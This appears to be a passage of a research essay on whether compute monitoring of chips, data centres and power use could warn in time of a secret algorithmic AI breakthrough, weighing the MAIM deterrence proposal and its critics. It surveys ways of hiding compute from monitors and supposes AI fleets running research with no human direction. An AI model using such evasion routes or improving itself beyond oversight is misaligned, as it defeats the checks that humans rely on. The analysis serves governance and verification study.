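# Whether compute monitoring could warn in time of an algorithmic breakthrough in AI

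## Strategic warning and what compute monitoring can see

Compute monitoring means tracking AI chips, data centres, electricity use and computing workloads to infer what AI work a company or state is doing. Outsiders can do much of this with satellite images, building permits and company accounts, but the rest requires cooperation from whoever runs the machines. "Compute" refers to both the work AI chips do and the chips available to do it. The work is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip carries out. The most advanced AI systems need so much compute that the buildings housing them draw as much power as small cities, according to *AI data centers*, a collection of data and reports from the research organisation Epoch AI. A government can therefore start assessing a rival's progress by counting its chips and data centres.

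A developer can also get ahead by making better use of the same chips. If the decisive gain came that way, a government monitoring only chips might learn of it late or not at all. How much that matters depends on what the government needs from a warning and how much AI progress is visible in hardware.

### What counts as warning

Strategic warning is notice of a coming threat, early and credible enough for a government to change its policy or posture before the threat arrives. Jack Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, defines it in terms of officials as much as analysts. Someone has to notice an important change in a threat and get it across to the people who set the country's level of readiness. It is hard for a warning to be both early and credible, because an analyst who waits for hard evidence will usually warn too late, but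 may persuade nobody without it. Waiting risks a missed detection, while warning early risks a false alarm that diverts money and leaders' attention from other threats.

Tactical warning is narrower. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Cynthia Grabo (2002) reserves the term for notice that attacking forces are already on the move, the kind a radar operator or front-line commander gets. A few hours of such notice may help the commander, but it gives political leaders little time to make and carry out a new decision.

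Grabo treats strategic warning as a judgement that an attack is probable, and she thinks analysts are wise to say little about when it will come. Japanese intelligence followed the Soviet build-up in the Far East from December 1944 and correctly concluded that the Soviet Union would attack in Manchuria. It judged that Soviet forces would be ready at any time after 1 August 1945, but the Japanese army there still had no immediate notice of the attack on the night of 8 August. Planned dates also change. Of 162 military operations that Grabo cites, about 44 per cent started later than planned and 5 per cent earlier. The equivalent for AI would be a judgement that a rival has probably acquired the means for a dangerous advance, without a prediction of the month.

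Warning of new capabilities is meant to prevent technological surprise. *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a National Academies report advising the US Army, describes surprise as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience, and adopts the Defense Intelligence Agency's list of four types. A rival may make a scientific breakthrough, reveal progress it had kept secret, move faster than expected along a known path, or put existing technology to a new use. The report's example of a new use is the German invasion of France in 1940. Germany's advantage came from concentrating its tanks in armoured divisions supported by infantry and aircraft; it did not yet have the superior heavy tanks it later became known for. An observer counting tanks would have missed this advantage, and one counting AI chips could similarly miss an advantage in how the chips are used.

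A warning is adequate only if its lead time is longer than the response time. Lead time runs from credible detection of a development to the moment it becomes dangerous, and response time is how long a government needs to assess the warning, decide and act. Lead time does not begin until someone believes the evidence. In 1940 the Dutch had an excellent source, the deputy chief of German counterintelligence, who gave them a week's notice of the attack of 10 May, but they did not even alert their forces. He had also passed on nearly all of the earlier dates for the attack, which Hitler is said to have postponed 29 times.

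Leaders can also receive a warning and fail to act on it. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, a US Army War College publication, recounts an argument by Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett that American intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet offensive and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They argue that presidents and defence officials, who were pursuing other policies, largely failed to recognise it. Grabo is more critical of the agencies over Korea. By official admission they had not expected the attack of June 1950, though she notes that some analysts had forecast it. On either account, response time includes the time it takes to persuade someone. Davis quotes a 1996 working group on intelligence reform, which concluded that a warning system should be judged more by whether the country was at the right level of readiness than by whether the event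 surprised anyone.

### The two factors in effective compute

To train an AI model, chips process enormous amounts of text or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Training and inference both use compute, and in both, some methods achieve more per operation than others. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute.

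Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains how researchers put efficiency on the same scale as hardware. Plot the capability of models against the compute that went into training them, and the result is a rising line. Now introduce an innovation, such as better filtering of the training data. Developers can reach each level of capability with less compute, so the line shifts to the left by some factor. That factor is the innovation's compute-equivalent gain. If it is three, an old result costs a third of what it did, and the old budget buys what would once have taken three times as much. Hence the identity on which the whole subject rests:

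effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose one developer quadruples its chips and triples its efficiency, while a rival adds no chips but improves its efficiency twelvefold. Effective compute rises twelvefold for both, but someone counting hardware would record a fourfold rise for the first developer and no change for the second.

The identity is a simplification because it treats efficiency as a single number that applies at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains it measures to scale-dependent innovations, whose compute-equivalent gain grows with the amount of compute used. For these innovations, the identity's two factors are not independent.

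Outsiders can estimate the physical factor far better than they can estimate efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that its figure for the power capacity of a data centre's computing equipment has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. No estimate of efficiency is comparably precise. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that efficiency in language models grows about 2.1-fold a year, while an earlier study found 2.83-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for models that match older ones with less training compute. It finds yearly reductions of between twofold and 400-fold, with a median of around tenfold, but calls this method quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, estimates roughly 16-fold to 60-fold.

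Some of that spread comes from measuring different things. MIRI tracks the model that reaches a given level of capability with the least compute, including levels that other models reached long before, rather than progress at the frontier. Even so, errors in a growth rate compound. Over two years, 2.1-fold annual growth comes to a little over fourfold, while 16-fold annual growth comes to 256-fold. These estimates also rely on models that outsiders can test, and a foreign observer could not test a model that never leaves the laboratory.

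### What the monitors observe

Chips are the natural place to start because a handful of designers account for most of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates these designers' quarterly deliveries from earnings reports, analysts' figures and press coverage. It converts the chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Most of the 90 per cent confidence intervals have an upper bound about twice the lower bound. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon.

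Sales figures show how large a stock of chips is and how fast it is growing, but not where the chips are or whether they are switched on. They also miss illegal sales. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. China is the country American monitors most want to understand, but they know the size of a large part of its stock only to within a factor of about five.

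Cross-checking compute estimates helps a little. The newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's compute a day apart. One used chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented Western capacity, and came to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, used the computing that Chinese AI services would need and came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the writer who estimated the workloads already knew the chip-based figure and admits to a good deal of guesswork.

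Chip ownership further complicates monitoring because most leading developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI. A separate Epoch AI project, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, therefore estimates how much compute each of these developers devotes to research, training and inference.

Large data centers are hard to disguise because chips get hot. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* singles out the cooling equipment as what makes these sites discoverable. In overhead images, an analyst looks for rows of units with fans on top, back-up generators along the walls, and a nearby substation. The analyst estimates each cooling unit's capacity from its type and the number and width of its fans, multiplies by the number of units, and divides by an allowance for other sources of heat to get the power available to the computers. Dividing that by the power each chip needs,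 including its share of the server's power, gives the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document.

The method can produce large errors when the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the cooling units at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size.

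A site in China shows that outsiders can track a data centre's construction without the owner's help. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. By 11 June 2025, images showed blurred colours over some of the cooling fans, a sign that they were turning, and Epoch AI counted the first building as operational. It later also looked for water vapour above the towers and cars parked in front of a building. By August 2026 it estimated the site's capacity at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, having inferred the chip types from reports and from what Huawei was making at the time. An outsider therefore had about twenty months between the clearing of the land and the first working building, with a dated estimate of the site's size at each stage.

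Such an estimate sets a ceiling on what the owner could compute. In theory, 81,000 H100-equivalents can perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If all of them worked on one training run for ninety days at 40 per cent of that rate (an assumed figure), they would complete about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about fifty times the 10²⁵ threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. An observer cannot tell from the fans whether Huawei or its customers are training anything there, what methods they are using or how well they are succeeding.

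Information about what chips will be used for tends to come from people. TechNode (2026), citing a Bloomberg report based on people familiar with the matter, wrote that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference, with no current plans for training. A satellite could eventually confirm the size of that installation, but could hardly show its intended use.

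Coverage is also patchy. Epoch AI's database held an estimated 46 per cent (range 30 to 79) of the world's AI compute in December 2026. It can miss sites below 100 megawatts, and some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more pessimistic than Epoch AI about finding hidden data centres, and recommend tracking the chips instead. They assume a well-resourced state that is trying to hide and can split a training run across many smaller sites, whereas Epoch AI mostly studies companies with little wish to hide.

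A data centre's power supply also leaves public records. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit documents list the generators' number and capacity. Gas turbines need a permit too, and grid operators sometimes announce large new loads. Unlike photographs, these records can show what is planned, although plans change and many governments do not put such documents online. The records can also be checked against other sources. For the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six different figures for the power of each building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Power figures alone do not show what kind of work a data centre is doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that climate simulation, molecular dynamics and financial modelling can look much the same as AI training on a power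 meter.

Monitors can learn more if the operator cooperates. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types and network layout for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable today, though they don't cover computers that a developer runs for itself. Cloud companies can also check who their customers are. Inspectors could count the chips in a data hall and leave cameras to make sure none go missing. Scher and Thiergart describe a remote version, in which a chip answers signals from servers around the world and the delay limits how far the chip can be from each server. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key that the chip uses to identify itself. Meters inside the chips could count operations directly, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had them.

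Even a perfect meter would measure only physical compute, not how much capability each operation produced. To assess efficiency, an inspector would need the code or the right to re-run a sample of declared work. Scher and Thiergart propose such re-runs for checking treaty compliance, but they call the shared, mutually trusted computing facility required a tall order. Even with such access, they list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification.

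### Gains that need no new building

Grabo writes that large troop deployments can almost never be hidden completely, though the last steps before an attack often are, and that once the deployments are complete the attacker can strike more or less when it likes. Data centres resemble the deployments. Once they are built, their owner can use a better method on them without any further construction that could be photographed. They are a weaker warning sign than troops, however, because an army massing on a border suggests an attack, while companies routinely build data centres for ordinary commercial reasons.

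A large gain in AI capability could arrive with few physical traces by three routes. The first is algorithmic insight, in which researchers find a better way to design or train a model. The discovery itself consists of ideas and code. The second is inference-time scaling, which improves a model's results by using more compute on each problem when the model runs. A developer can do this on chips it installed to serve customers. The third is automated AI research, in which AI systems speed up the search for better methods by doing the work of AI researchers and engineers with little or no human direction. A rapid rise in capability from such research, on roughly the same hardware, would be a software-driven capability jump. Writers who expect each improvement to speed up the next call it a software intelligence explosion.

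Early signs suggest that AI is speeding up the engineering side. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the people who work on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, now more often merge code that would represent a very high level of effort. They did so on about 2 per cent of their working days in the second quarter of 2025 and on about 8 per cent a year later. This is only one software project, and faster coding is still some way from fully automated research.

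Intelligence agencies have faced a similar problem before. Davis recounts how a 1998 commission on ballistic missiles, led by Donald Rumsfeld, faulted American analysts for relying on the evidence they could see and on the Soviet pattern of weapons development. The commission argued that a state might buy or steal missile technology and deploy it without the elaborate tests that analysts were waiting to detect. Unless analysts could rule out such a path, it said, they had to work out what it would mean. People who have considered hidden paths in AI disagree about how much they matter. Some hold that algorithmic gains will stay visible, because finding and exploiting them takes so much compute that anyone watching the chips will see the effort. Others expect that a breakthrough could escape compute monitoring altogether, or raise capability faster than governments can react. Still others think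 that late warning is good enough, because rivals can respond during the time it takes to turn a more capable AI model into military or economic power.

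## The view that algorithmic gains stay visible because they need compute

People who trust compute monitoring accept that algorithms matter. They argue in five steps that rivals would still see the gains coming:

1. Researchers have to test ideas in experiments, and experiments use compute.
2. To gain much from a good idea, a developer must apply it in a large training run or spend a great deal of compute running the finished model.
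3. Work on that scale needs scarce chips and large, hot, power-hungry sites.
4. Rival states can see those sites and chips.
5. The passage from visible activity to a decisive capability takes long enough for rivals to act.

### How much rests on each premise

The argument could hold even without the premise about experiments. If a few people found a powerful method using a handful of chips, monitors would miss the discovery but could still detect the developer applying it, so the warning would come later. The premise about large-scale application matters more, because monitors would detect neither the discovery nor the use of a method that took little compute for both.

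Some innovations fit both premises well. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 to 50 at large scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scale-dependent innovations like this one from those that improve efficiency at any scale. In the small-scale tests that Epoch AI describes, scale-dependent innovations brought little benefit or made models worse, so a researcher with a small cluster might discard an innovation as important as the transformer. Innovations that help at any scale fit the argument badly, since a small experiment can reveal them and a small developer can use them.

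The developer with the most chips should usually gain the most from a new method. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets each developer reach higher performance on its existing budget. The biggest investor in compute therefore reaches a new capability first, and it has moved well ahead by the time a developer with a moderate budget reaches the same capability.

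That model assumes that every developer gets every improvement, but secrecy could change which developer is ahead. If a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute found a method with a twentyfold gain and kept it secret, it would have twice the leader's effective compute. Monitors concentrating on the largest fleets would be watching the wrong developer. The transformer's gain was about that large, but only at large scale, so the small developer might still need more chips to benefit from such a method.

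Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) work out how small a site must be before it is hard to spot. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs an array of cooling towers that looks out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment could belong to a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre shipping container. They cite a program for recognising data centres in satellite images that found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below.

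Some serious AI work has used too few chips for satellites to detect reliably. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours for its final training run, according to Epoch AI. Spread over sixty days, that is about 1,900 chips, or a fifth of the number satellites reliably detect. The chip-hour figure excludes earlier experiments, and the leading developers have since moved to far larger sites. A single building at the OpenAI site in Abilene draws at least seventy times the power such a cluster would need.

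The algorithmic progress that monitors are worried about also makes monitoring harder. Koopmanschap and Barten note that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, so inspectors have to find ever smaller sites. Chips are improving too, and Scher and Thiergart cite an increase of about 1.6-fold a year in computing per watt. Combined with 2.1-fold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency, a low estimate, this would cut the power needed for any fixed capability more than threefold a year. Work that takes a 100-megawatt site today would need less than 10 megawatts in about two years. A defender of the view can answer that the decisive capability will be a new one, at the frontier, where developers will still want every chip they can get. That seems right for the first state to reach it, but it is less reassuring about the second or third, which could need less compute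 by then.

Whether rivals can see a large site depends on how hard its owner tries to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to their owners. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They think concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but cannot rule it out.

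*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers a cluster of that size on the seabed and finds it feasible only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. It treats mines and excavated caverns as a greater concern, because technicians could reach the machines and the builders could pass off construction as mining. Naval reactors could supply power instead of the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that at least a hundred already exist, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

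If the last premise fails, monitors may detect everything but still be too late. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Some of their critics expect days or weeks. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also thinks a rival would probably have time to notice. He accepts that a large algorithmic breakthrough could take the rival by surprise, but says this would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress. That record is a reason to think a sudden jump is unlikely, but it wouldn't help a government see one coming.

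### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known strategy that relies on this kind of visibility is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed in March 2025. They expect that if a rival were turning a lead in AI into lasting dominance, any great power would threaten to disable the rival's project, and would carry out the threat if it failed as a deterrent. The methods range from cyberattacks to sabotage of a nearby power plant to missile strikes on data centres, and they favour the milder ones.

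The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a state threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone will have noticed. MAIM instead requires the threatening state to act before a project succeeds, so it must know by then that the project exists, where it is and roughly how far it has got.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* lists mutual observation as one of the proposal's four main concerns, along with communication and verification, effective sabotage techniques, and placing data centres away from cities. The proposal calls for states to agree on transparency, and its verification measures include checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

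Hendrycks expects states to monitor more than chips. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), he said that nobody could run a secret Manhattan Project for AI today, because satellites would show a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert and people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing. He also called American AI "basically an open book" to China, saying that a single undiscovered flaw in Slack, the messaging service, would let Chinese intelligence read the internal discussions of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

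He does not want the companies to become spy-proof. Making them so would take many years, drive away staff and, he thinks, make the rivalry less stable. He compares leaving them open to spying to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another inspect them. Delaney infers that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should want the companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity.

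All this describes what China can see of the United States. The ease with which China could read American messages gives American officials little reason to expect warning of a Chinese breakthrough. In the same interview, Hendrycks said it would make sense for the United States to get better at spying on programmes abroad, which implies that American visibility into China still needs work.

### The reply to critics

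Jason Ross Arnold argued that states cannot observe a rival's AI development well enough for MAIM to be safe. Wildeford and Delaney listed limited visibility and unclear red lines among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons in their essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja answered these and other critics in September 2025.

They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could push states into early or mistaken escalation, but say that any race to superintelligence carries that danger and that MAIM at least proposes ways to reduce it. This is a fair defence of MAIM against other strategies, but it doesn't support the premise that rivals can see what matters. Their account of the danger assumes that rivals sometimes cannot.

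Hendrycks and Khoja do name a red line, an "intelligence recursion" in which a huge fleet of AI systems engineers the next generation with no human direction. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives a similar example. No one knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if its incursions always went unpunished.

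In both examples the defender can see what the other side has done, because a blackout is obvious and the jet shows up on radar. The attacker is uncertain about how the defender will respond, which may well make it cautious. But with a secret algorithm, the defender may not know that anything has happened. A vague threat can still deter a state that fears discovery, but a state confident that it can keep the algorithm secret has much less reason to worry.

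Hendrycks and Khoja's strongest point is about verification. They think the threat of sabotage would give states the strong reason they need to accept inspections. A rival that refused to talk and hardened its sites would give others ample evidence of its intentions. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* provides some evidence that hiding can itself be a sign. It finds that an underwater data centre built for evasion would have a very different engineering signature from a commercial one. But a developer with a better algorithm and enough chips does not need to build one.

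Delaney, who has argued both sides, estimates about a 70 per cent chance that China would come to expect a near-total loss of power if the United States alone built superintelligence. He gives a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Together, these estimates imply about a one-in-four chance that MAIM would happen. The 70 per cent figure includes his doubts about whether China would notice in time.

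### What exactly stays visible

The strong form of this view is that rivals can see the breakthrough itself, either while researchers are finding it or when a developer uses it. The weak form is that they can see only the few actors able to exploit one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) supports the weak form. According to its abstract, large compute investors "tend to develop new capabilities first", so a government that knows who has the most chips knows which actors to watch.

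Under MAIM, a state only has to know where a rival's data centres are to threaten them, but it has to know what they are being used for to decide when to attack.

A state might already have a million H100-equivalents, all at known addresses. Its researchers could then find a method that makes training ten times as efficient and tell no one outside the project.

The discovery did need experiments, as the argument requires. But Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development, assumes that a laboratory working at full speed gives half its compute to making models more capable, 5 per cent to safety research and the rest to customers. All three kinds of work run on the same chips. On those proportions, half a million H100-equivalents were already in use for research, and the experiments behind the new method were a few among many.

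Using the method would be no easier to spot. A tenth of the fleet, running for ninety days at 40 per cent of its theoretical rate, could complete about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, more than Huawei's whole Horinger site could in the same time. With the new method, that run would achieve as much as 6 × 10²⁷ operations with the old one. The buildings, cooling and chip count would stay the same. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), identifying the models at a site would require the owner to monitor and report how the computers there are used.

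If a state moved chips from customers to research, customers might notice worse service and so reveal the move. In Gan's model, research needs four times the compute to go twice as fast, so moving half of the customers' chips would speed it up by only about 20 per cent, and moving all of them by about 38 per cent. The tenfold method matters far more, and the state can use it without disrupting anyone's service.

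The strong claim therefore fails for this state, unless a spy, a defector or an inspector reports the method. The weak claim still holds, because the state was on every rival's list before it discovered anything. But the state stays on the list whether or not it has made a breakthrough, so its presence there shows only that it could exploit one. Rivals would have to stay on alert for years or accept that they might miss the breakthrough. Delaney describes a related problem for MAIM, in which a country could enlarge its stock of chips and its training runs so gradually that no single step gave a rival cause to intervene.

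Hendrycks and Khoja's red line is hard to monitor for the same reason. In his interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks imagined a company going from about 200 researchers to 100,000 AI copies of world-class researchers, each working at a hundred times human speed. Those copies could run on chips the company had used to answer customers' questions the day before.

The time to respond shrinks as the known fleet of chips grows. Gan imagines two countries that agree to stop making their models more capable but keep adding chips, so that each country's compute doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, a country six months behind the leader would need twelve months of secret work to catch up. Two years later, with sixteen times the compute, it would need 5.7 months. The figures are illustrative, but it is plausible that chips bought openly during the pause would speed up a later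 secret effort.

The same fleet is much easier to monitor if its owner consents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect on-site inspection and monitoring to be technically enough to police the chips at a known site, with cutting the power as a last resort. They think hidden sites would be much harder to police, and they do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising ways to check whether a country is keeping to limits on research, and separates those for declared chips from those for covert projects. In Gan's example, both countries have reason to keep to the pause for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly 32 months, and doubling it means they would have no reason to start.

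## The view that a breakthrough could escape or outrun compute monitoring

Sceptics of compute monitoring expect it to fail in one of two ways. A breakthrough might escape the monitors because it changes nothing they watch, or it might outrun them, so that they see the signs but the rival has its new capability before their government decides what to do. Jason Ross Arnold worries about both in an August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks and Khoja answered a month later. He thinks MAIM could work, but only if its supporters repair the part that depends on states observing each other.

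### Why a rival is hard to watch

Arnold argues that hardware is a poor proxy for AI progress. The MAIM proposal focuses mostly on compute, chips and data centres. Arnold would have states also track new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning more from less data, along with talent and energy. Otherwise, he warns, American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and prepare to sabotage a dash for superintelligence, when China was only building a nationwide cloud service. They might also miss a powerful new model design and do nothing while China pulled ahead. His additions are sensible, but they are much harder to observe than hardware. Algorithms can't be photographed, so his remedy depends on publications, spies and people who talk.

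Arnold also expects progress to come in spurts, which would shorten the period in which a rival can see that a project is getting close and still stop it. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "fast takeoff", which would last minutes, hours or days, but Arnold's argument also works with a slower one. A government that fears its rival is close but cannot be sure can either wait for better information and risk permanent defeat, or attack now and risk starting a war over nothing. The rival can see that the government faces this choice, and so has a reason to strike first. Poor information can therefore cause a crisis even when nobody has made a breakthrough.

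AI development is also hard to monitor because it is dispersed. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models and several more in allied countries, some with many sites. He thinks China can monitor American work more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese work, because security at American companies is lax, while Chinese companies work closely with a state that has few limits on domestic surveillance. American analysts do benefit from Chinese companies often publishing their models. Dispersal makes ideas harder to track than hardware, because the largest training runs still use conspicuous sites, while a team with a good idea could be in any of those laboratories.

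If hardware reveals so little, states will rely more on spying, which Arnold worries can itself escalate a crisis. A spy who can judge how near a laboratory is to a breakthrough may also be able to steal it, and the victim cannot easily tell which the spy intended. States would also have reason to spread false information to make themselves look further behind than they are. Hendrycks hopes that leaky companies will promote stability, but Arnold doubts that either side would accept the other's spying on those terms. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some spying, but botched missions still came close to causing dangerous escalation.

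MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), published four months before Arnold's essay, reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of deterrence. A threat deters only if the other side must cross a red line to do the forbidden thing and the state making the threat can see it cross. MIRI objects that Hendrycks's red line, fully automated AI research, comes about as late as one could. Using AI to write software would still be acceptable, yet a developer could go from there to a decisive weapon in very little time.

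Drawing the line earlier, at the capabilities that would make such research possible, is also difficult. A company that tries to build the best programming model will probably also make it better at AI research, even if it does not intend to. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software, and they often make a finished model more capable by training it further or giving it tools. A foreign government would be trying to learn from a distance what the developers do not yet know.

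MIRI also considers it circular to argue that threats of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections. The sabotage is supposed to follow when a rival crosses the line, but without inspections nobody can tell whether it has. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that refusing inspections would itself be evidence, but this does not cover a rival that lets inspectors count its chips while keeping its code secret.

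MIRI, one of the firmest critics of MAIM's red lines, prefers red lines around hardware that outsiders can count, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. These limits would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, but states could check that everyone was complying. Better algorithms cause problems for both plans, even though MIRI would have states stop the hardware build-up, while MAIM would have them let it continue and try to judge what it is for.

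### More work from known chips, and smaller sites worth finding

The multiplier problem is that a secret gain in efficiency multiplies what known chips can do. If a rival has 100,000 chips at mapped sites and finds a training method four times as efficient, those chips do the work of 400,000, and satellite images show no change.

Counting chips more carefully would do little to solve this problem. Suppose monitors estimate that a rival has 100,000 chips, and the estimate is accurate to within a factor of 1.4, the margin Epoch AI gives for its power estimates. The true number is then between about 71,000 and 140,000. If efficiency may have risen up to fourfold, the rival could have the equivalent of between 71,000 and 560,000 chips. Even a perfect count would leave a range of 100,000 to 400,000. A lack of known locations is not the main obstacle either. The Washington Times (2025) describes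 a report by the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project that gave the locations and computing capacity of 207 Chinese AI data centres.

Sanderson and colleagues give a real example. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, while Llama 3.1 405B, a comparable or slightly weaker model from the American company Meta, took 30.84 million on better chips. An observer judging by chip-hours would have rated Meta's effort eleven times as large. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and better algorithms may not explain the whole difference. But V3's design explains part of it, because the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion internal numbers at a time.

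The multiplier can also be less than one. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, whom Heim and Huang quote in the newsletter ChinaTalk, said his side needed twice the computing power to get the same results, and twice as much again because it learned less from its data, a fourfold handicap in total. He may have had a different date or competitor in mind, so this need not contradict the comparison with Meta. Still, a monitor could not tell from a chip count alone whether to adjust its estimate of DeepSeek's capabilities up or down.

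Efficiency gains also reduce the size of the sites that monitors need to find. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers a ban on training runs above a set amount of compute. Such a ban works only if dangerous models need large clusters and models trained below the limit are harmless. Better algorithms gradually undermine both conditions. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

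If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, then in about two years a capability that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today would take fewer than 10,000, the number that satellites can reliably spot. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, MIRI's high estimate, that would take less than seven months, and after two years 28 chips would be enough. MIRI's estimate is the right kind of measurement here because it tracks the model that needs the least compute at each level of capability, but the rate might not last for two years. Barnett sees the end point as a dangerous model that someone could train on a single consumer chip, by which time controls based on compute would probably be infeasible.

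Two further developments would erode the threshold faster. If developers learn to train a model across many small clusters, each cluster can stay below the limit. Internet providers might notice the traffic between them, but Barnett thinks a competent adversary could disguise it. And a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a small cluster, so a state that stole a finished model would not need a large site. Barnett sees one advantage for monitors, which is that few researchers can advance the frontier, and a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing.

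The multiplier problem prevents monitors from correctly interpreting activity at sites they know about, while threshold erosion prevents them from finding other sites. The multiplier problem depends on secrecy, because once a method is public, analysts can allow for it when they interpret a chip count. Threshold erosion hardly depends on secrecy and continues even when everyone publishes everything, because published methods let small developers catch up. An inspector who could read the code at a declared site might discover a hidden multiplier, but would learn nothing about an undeclared cluster.

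A multiplier could cause surprise by helping a leading state do something no one has done before. Erosion usually brings an existing capability within reach of more people, so the surprise is about who has it. Barnett adds that nobody knows in advance how much spread is too much, so he wants governments to act before the signs are clear.

### DeepSeek-R1 as the standard example

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Investors panicked over how little it seemed to have cost. Arnold uses R1 as his main example of progress that a hardware count would miss, and quotes a report that American officials had not expected it.

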